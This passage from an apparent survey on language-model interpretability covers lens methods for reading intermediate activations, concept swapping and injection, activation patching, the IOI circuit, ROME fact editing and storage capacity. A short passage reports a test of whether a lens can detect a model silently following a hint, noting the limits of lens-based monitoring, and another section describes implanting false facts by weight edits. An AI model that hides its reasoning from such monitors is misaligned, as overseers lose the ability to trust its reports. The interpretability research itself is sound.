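| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, Coconut and CODI didn't need the hidden steps, although Coconut's steps looked like a search. On arithmetic, both models did much worse without them. But the version of Coconut with mixed training stages did better without them, so hidden steps can clearly affect the answer without helping.

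A model might use its hidden steps when they are present but still be able to answer without them. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a question with a different answer and copied in the hidden steps from the original question. On the graph task, this did almost nothing to restore the original answer. On arithmetic, copying all the steps together restored much of the original behaviour in Coconut and CODI. Greatly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's hidden vectors also changed some of its graph answers, so the vectors could still affect the output. These were small models with six hidden steps, and larger ones may behave differently.

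*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports a case where hidden reasoning does affect the answer. The researchers studied a model that can switch between written and hidden steps. They tested it on competition mathematics by zeroing the hidden state, replacing it with a random vector of the same length, or skipping it. The hidden step was causally important, but nearly all of its effect came from the single transition into hidden reasoning. At every later hidden step, the model was already almost certain to return to text, and only a required minimum number of steps prevented this. The number of hidden steps is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the model has done.

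## Reading the intermediate layers of transformers

An ordinary transformer can also use hidden steps, even when it answers in a single forward pass. For example, if a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model would normally have to infer that the animal is a spider before answering 8, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Researchers can look for such steps in the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, so the intermediate versions have the same length as the final one. Researchers can therefore apply the output matrix, which produces the token scores, to any of them and get a ranked list of tokens. Unlike a probe, this method requires no labelled examples. In a plain convolutional network, each layer replaces the previous feature maps with new ones, often of a different number and size, so the weights that produce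 the final scores don't fit the intermediate maps.

### Three lenses

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate vector h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the problems that Belrose and colleagues found with the logit lens in 2023. Vectors drift further apart the more layers separate them, the readings favour some tokens, and the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

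Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h + Ah + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used about 65 million tokens to train a tuned lens for each of three models.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in the intermediate vector would change the final vector, at the same position t and at later positions t′, and averages the result over many texts:

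J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. Estimating J takes one backward pass per text for each coordinate of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, though as few as ten were enough to beat the other two lenses. Once J is known, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the usual output step.

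### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and its final vector gives their scores directly. At a middle layer the vector is (3, 1). The later layers swap the two coordinates by adding (−2, 2), so the final vector is (1, 3) and the model outputs "dog".

The logit lens takes h = (3, 1) as the scores and ranks "cat" first. Raising the first coordinate of h by 1 raises the final score of "dog" by 1, and raising the second by 1 does the same for "cat", so the J-lens uses a matrix J with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Jh is then (1, 3), which correctly puts "dog" first.

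Averaging makes the J-lens less exact in a real model, where later layers behave differently in different texts. If those layers swapped the coordinates in three texts out of four and left them unchanged in the fourth, Jh would be (1.5, 2.5). The J-lens would still rank "dog" first, which would be wrong for the fourth text.

A tuned lens could also learn the swap. It differs from the J-lens when an activation predicts the output without causing it. Suppose a coordinate is 1 whenever a text is about spiders, and in the training texts another part of the network always raises the score of "eight" in the same places. The tuned lens will learn to turn this coordinate into "eight" because it is trained to predict the output. The J-lens will not, because changing the coordinate alone does not change that score.

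This seems to happen in practice. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. For one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 its readings were fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

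The J-lens recovered the most steps on all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, though its lead over the logit lens was sometimes modest. It was the worst of the three methods at predicting the model's next token. Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in these tests. Most of the gain came from including later positions, where a model might eventually write the word.

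### Swapping one concept for another

A word in a reading may name something that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues edited the activations. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that raises its score in the reading. For two tokens, let V hold their vectors. The swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives how much of each vector is in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. In the cat-and-dog example, this changes (3, 1) to (1, 3), and the model outputs "cat".

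When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer for the number of legs on the web-spinning animal changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the matching new answer ranked first after a swap in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent changed all the answers to match. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens.

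One objection is that the vector for "France" might already contain some of "Paris", so swapping countries would also swap capitals. If so, swapping the answers directly should work at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the objection, but on some prompts he examined in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, both swaps worked about equally well.

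Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether J-lens vectors matter more than other directions for the same concept. They found each concept's direction without the J-lens, by averaging activations, then split that direction into a J-space part, which a sum of a few J-lens vectors can reproduce, and a remainder. They ran two tests, one in which the model had to choose an item, such as a sport, and name it, and another in which it had to answer two-step questions.

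| What the researchers swapped | Chosen item: new item among the top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. Its effect on naming is unsurprising, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output words. Its effect on two-step questions is stronger evidence that the model uses these directions in its computation, because the model never writes the swapped word.

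### Injecting and deleting concepts

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the vector for "lightning" to the activations on the prompt. The model named lightning when it answered the question, but not earlier in its reply. This timing is evidence against the explanation that the vector simply makes "lightning" more likely everywhere.

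The effect depended on a few attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that did this best, the rate at which the model named an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

To test what the model can do without these directions, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was about to output, so that the test would not simply block its answers. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The model still wrote fluent text, and its scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage barely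 changed. The quality of its summaries, translations and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Yet scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, also fell well below Haiku's, so the boundary is not simply between reasoning and recall. Part of the difference may be whether the model chooses an answer from a list or produces one.

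Swaps gave a cleaner comparison because several tasks could use the same fact. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space* describes these as two routes for using the same fact and says the swap disrupts only one of them.

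In the Spanish test, the word appeared in the readings even when the model didn't need it there. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, though no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Changing the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same edit didn't affect where the model broke lines. The absence of a piece of information from the readings therefore doesn't show that a network lacks it or isn't using it.

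### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop one version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they see a close parallel in how the J-space works. One representation in the J-space can serve many tasks, and routine processing can bypass the J-space.

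They also identify testable differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and in their first draft they objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues later added a test that blends the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changes smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it stays close to the activation for one country or the other and switches abruptly between them.

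Dehaene and Naccache also thought the capacity looked too high, because about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, while human working memory holds three or four items. They suspected that many vectors described the same thing. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, the readings contained only about six words at any point, and one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few, including words the model had not yet read. So counting words in a reading overstates how many separate things the model is tracking.

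Transformers still differ from the brain's workspace in two ways. The brain's workspace relies on feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a forward pass, although successive layers can carry out successive steps. The theory also predicts neurons specialised for the workspace, whereas J-lens vectors are overlapping directions in activations that also carry other information.

### Clearer readings in early layers

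In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing that corresponds to words, or errors build up as the gradient passes back through the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation, at least in part. The R-lens computes J with the rules that layer-wise relevance propagation uses for normalization layers, activation functions and gated products, without changing the model's outputs.

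In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens and in layer 14 with the J-lens. The layer 2 reading could reflect only an association between the two words. But on nearly all the models tested, deleting the R-lens direction for an intermediate step lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions much more than deleting the J-lens direction did. On the smallest models, the R-lens readings were no better than the J-lens readings.

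Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on this with the J++ lens. Some positions give very noisy gradients, which distort an average that weights all positions equally. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but describe the work as preliminary.

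### Where the readings fail

All these lenses can show only tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. Nanda's replication on Qwen shows how much the vocabulary matters, because Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. One of these tokens, which means "what does it mean", appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that might have been prose. Pushing activations away from such tokens made the model worse at working out the context, though Nanda calls these results preliminary.

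A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might describe an answer the model has reached or three separate associations. The J-lens also averages over all later positions, so it mixes near positions with more distant ones. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, separate the two and report that this makes correct intermediate concepts much easier to read.

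*MicroLens* (2026) shows that the best direction for an edit depends on the edit's purpose. Adding the logit-lens direction at the last token made a model output a different capital city for 90% of items from layer 7, while the J-lens direction reached 90% only from layer 28. The logit-lens direction passes almost unchanged to the output near the end of a computation. The J-lens was far better for replacing a country that the model still had to reason about. In two tests, J-lens swaps achieved 79% and 62% of the effect of pasting in the activation computed for the new country, while logit-lens swaps at the same layers succeeded on only 2% and 16% of items.

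How well the J-lens works may also depend on model size. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method's results on a small, early language model. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and left open how the J-space changes with size.

Nanda recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them. A commenter on his review tested whether the lens could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the text, and this lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Auditors who use lenses to monitor models therefore need to check what they could have learned from the text alone.

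### Translating activations into sentences

Other tools produce whole sentences, which can express relations and concepts that have no single token. Gurnee and colleagues describe three kinds, the simplest of which needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from a model, then prompts the same model to describe a neutral word, replacing that word's activation with the copied one. The model then continues the text.

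The second kind trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains an activation, a question (for instance, about the text that produced the activation) and a known answer. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, is trained without known answers. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

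A language model writes fluently whatever the activation contains, so fluency is no evidence that a translation is correct. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these tools require much more computation than the J-lens and carry a greater risk of inventing content. A question-answering model can also do the reasoning itself, as a powerful probe can. If an activation contains "animal" and "spins webs", the tool might answer "spider" even though the original model had not yet reached that step.

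Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out errors in the description either. Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 0.5), and the sign of the last number shows whether the model treats a statement as true. A description that gets this wrong might produce the reconstruction (4, 3, −0.5). The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 25.25, so the reconstruction is about 96% accurate by this measure, even though the description is wrong about whether the model treats the statement as true. Small components can matter a great deal, as the J-space parts did in the swap experiments with only 6–15% of the variance. Invented details may add no reconstruction error at all if the second model ignores them.

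Nanda considers the match between J-lens readings and natural-language autoencoders some support for both, but notes that both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors. Their agreement may therefore reflect a shared weakness. He is not confident enough in the autoencoders to treat their translations as the correct answer when testing other methods. A stronger check than comparing tools is to edit the part of the activation that a sentence in the translation supposedly describes, then see whether the model's answer changes as the sentence implies.

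## Where facts are stored: experiments that change activations and weights

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside a model, its answer about the capital changed to match, so some later part of the model must have supplied the new capital. Lens readings don't show which weights supplied it. To find out, researchers switch off parts of the network, copy activations from one run into another, or rewrite the weights, and then check whether the model's answer changes.

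### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation switches off one component of a language model, such as an attention head, to measure its effect on the output. If the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the effect is how much the probability of "Paris" falls. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but the output may never normally be zero. If an activation always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on it as a constant of about 10, and setting it to zero would disrupt them whatever the prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros and used averages over other prompts instead. Averaging over prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in" would keep the information that a place comes next and remove only the information about which place.

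Activation patching takes the replacement from a single second run:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all its activations.
2. Run it on a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first run.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the first run, 0.01 in the second and 0.40 in the third. The copied activation then restores (0.40 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 44%, of the difference. Repeating the third step for every layer and position maps where the information about Paris is.

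Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. This tests whether the model needs the original activation, while the steps above test whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can disagree. Let a and b be two components that are both 1 when the model reads about the Eiffel Tower and both 0 otherwise:

| Output | Restore only a | Remove only a | Remove both |
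|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either is enough | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| a · b: both are needed | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls to 0 |

If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant, as occlusion does with duplicate inputs. Restoring them one at a time shows that each can produce the answer, but not how much each contributes when both are active.

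### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues used patching to study how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. For the patching, they took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is clearly correct.

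Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a head, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only influences other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the replacement only to chosen receivers, such as the final logits. They started at the logits and worked backward:

- **Name movers**, in two late layers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
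- **S-inhibition heads** (S is for subject) change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John".
- **Duplicate-token and induction heads** detect that "John" has already appeared. They pass on mainly the position of the first "John", not the name itself.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers ablated all the other heads, the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

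The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids outputting whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%.

Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do little to move the name, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect this results from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have dismissed the name movers, which are the model's main route to the answer.

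Because of these backup heads, a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the results. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The model also couldn't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, whose role the researchers left unexplained. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) add in *Summing Up the Facts* that comparing "Mary" with "John" ignores how the model comes to predict a name at all.

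### MLP layers as key-value memories

Attention heads could copy "Mary" from the prompt, but "The Eiffel Tower is in" doesn't contain "Paris", so the model must get it from its weights. About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, without its constant terms, as

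FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector at one position and f is a function such as ReLU. The key kᵢ holds the weights into neuron i, and the value vᵢ holds the weights out of it. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, which then adds a multiple of its value to the residual stream. In the toy network with output y = 2h₁ + 5h₂, the neuron h₁ has the key (1, 3) and the value 2. For the input (2, 1), the dot product with the key is 5, so the neuron adds 5 × 2 = 10. Unlike the keys and values in attention, these are fixed weights.

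Geva and colleagues examined 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. In early layers, the fragments often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In later layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

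The researchers read the values by applying the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does. In the upper layers, the top word matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating fragment for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance, so a small share of neurons do link a pattern to its next word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron, so predictions usually come from many neurons together.

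### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to look for where facts are stored. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "The Space Needle", rather than using a second prompt, and then restored activations from the clean run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers held the MLP outputs at this token at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer had any effect, which suggests that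 those layers work through the MLP layers above them.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers add stored information about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same location in models that fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. This suggests that the location does not depend on processing text from left to right, although in a left-to-right model the last token is the first position with access to the whole name.

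### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues changed a fact by editing one MLP layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that returns v when multiplied by k. A key here is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons, so a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. To make the key k* return a new value v*, ROME sets

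Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Including it minimises the total squared change to the answers for those keys.

Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and C is also the identity. For the new matrix to map the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1), Λ must be (−1, 1). The new matrix then has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

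| Key | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit doesn't change the answer for the key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the edited key, but it shifts the answer for (1, 1), which overlaps with it. If (1, 0) stood for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 1) for the Louvre, an edit that placed the tower in Rome would also change the model's output about the Louvre.

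A better choice of C can reduce the damage but cannot always prevent it. If C comes from the two other keys in the table, the edited matrix returns (0.5, 0.5) for (0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) for (1, 1). The total squared change falls from 2 to 1, but now both answers are wrong. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have more room for keys that barely overlap.

For a real edit, k* is the average of the layer's activations at the subject's last token, after 50 short random openings. An optimiser finds the v* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

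| Method | Prefers the new fact | Prefers it in paraphrases | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed the intended facts with little damage to similar ones. But volunteers found text from the edited models somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning, and the edited models generated false details that fit the new facts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

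A ROME edit may also be detectable. Each row of the change to the weight matrix is a multiple of the same vector (in the example, the rows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0)). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern may reveal the edited layer.

### Facts that should follow from an edit

A ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't guarantee that the model will also place it in Italy or stop treating it as a Paris landmark. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is probably because the model retrieves the new value only when it produces the key for the Space Needle, and a prompt that mentions only Seattle wouldn't be expected to produce that key.

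Two sets of questions, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, test whether an edit carries over to related facts, including conclusions that take several steps of reasoning. Editing methods that reliably changed the target fact often failed these tests. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study, QAEdit, which found that edits work less well when people ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, and when researchers make many edits in a row. High scores on CounterFact can therefore overstate how well an edit would work in practice.

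In practice, the aim is usually to make many edits, since a company with an outdated model would want to correct thousands of facts. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). Editing methods need further changes for models that don't write from left to right. In masked diffusion models, an answer of several tokens can be partly filled in when the model uses the edited fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* therefore includes partly filled-in answers when computing the edit, which restores much of the lost performance.

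Nearly all of this evidence concerns statements that link a subject to an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers favour such facts because they are easy to edit and score. Researchers do not yet know whether other kinds of learning are equally local.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this match also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact in several layers.

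Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's success rate was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they used other editing methods, tested paraphrases, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely matches the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

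Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and layer 9 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 9 add 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 5 still adds 3 to the score for "Paris". They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

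A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact before the edit. Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore the answer, but the weights that supplied that information may be in an earlier layer. Hase and colleagues don't reject tracing altogether, because it helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit.

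### Adding up several sources

Chughtai and colleagues studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b uses information it has retrieved about a subject. They split each attention head's effect on the logits according to the tokens the head attended to.

Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it. For the Eiffel Tower, such associations include "Paris", "iron" and "France". Other heads attend to the relation, "is in the country of", and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of answers that fit the relation. A small example shows how a sum can be right when its parts are wrong:

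| Source | France | Paris | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither source alone gives "France" the highest score, but their sum does. The heads that read from the subject often retrieve facts irrelevant to the question. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" when the question was about Michael Jordan's country. Removing one source in such a model may lower the correct answer's score without changing the top answer. This redundancy differs from that of the backup name movers, which became important only after an ablation.

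Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

If removing one head or neuron has no effect, the model may still use it together with others to recall a fact. Researchers can test for this by removing components in groups, but even a 26-head circuit has too many subsets to try them all.

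### How much the weights can hold

Some researchers measure how much a model can store rather than where it stores it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details, so the amount of information in each detail is easy to calculate. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer together take about 47 bits.

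Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's performance to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 appearances of each fact. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of two.

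*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of random strings instead. A token chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits to specify. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of ¼, specifying it takes only 2 more bits, so the model has memorised 8. GPT-style models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

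These two numbers measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can use to answer new questions, such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" Morris and colleagues counted any information that makes the exact training strings easier to reproduce, even if the model could never use it in an answer. For real text, they subtracted what a larger reference model could predict, so a model that has learned arithmetic gets no memorisation score for a correct sum. Because the definitions differ, and the experiments also used different data and training, the 1.6 bits between the two estimates are not a separate store of useless memories.

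Later work doesn't agree on a single figure for how many bits each weight stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers to memorise random labels and measured only about 0.78 bits per weight. It describes its measurements as amounts the models achieved, not as upper limits for the architecture.

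The capacity results also limit how few weights can store the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li could round the weights to 8 bits each without reducing the capacity of 2 bits per weight. Since no weight can then hold more than 8 bits, at least a quarter of the weights must have helped to store the facts. They also trained transformers without MLP layers, which came close to the same 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times. Attention layers can therefore store facts when a model has no MLP layers, although this doesn't show that they do so in ordinary models.

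## Whether neurons or learned features are the right units

The circuit that determines whether a model outputs "Mary" or "John" consists of whole attention heads, and ROME edits a whole weight matrix. Explaining a network in more detail requires smaller units, and researchers disagree about whether these should be neurons or learned features, which are directions in activation space that a second network finds through training. If individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable, researchers have to train the second network before they can study the original, and its errors carry over into their explanations.

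The best-known evidence against neurons comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata describes two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's project on automatic neuron descriptions, which Cammarata had started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

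### Three features in two neurons

Superposition has been the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data, so they knew the true features in advance. Such a network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of hidden values h and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

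x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose there are three features but only two hidden neurons, and b is zero. The network can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Active features | Hidden neurons | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Recovered features |
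|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

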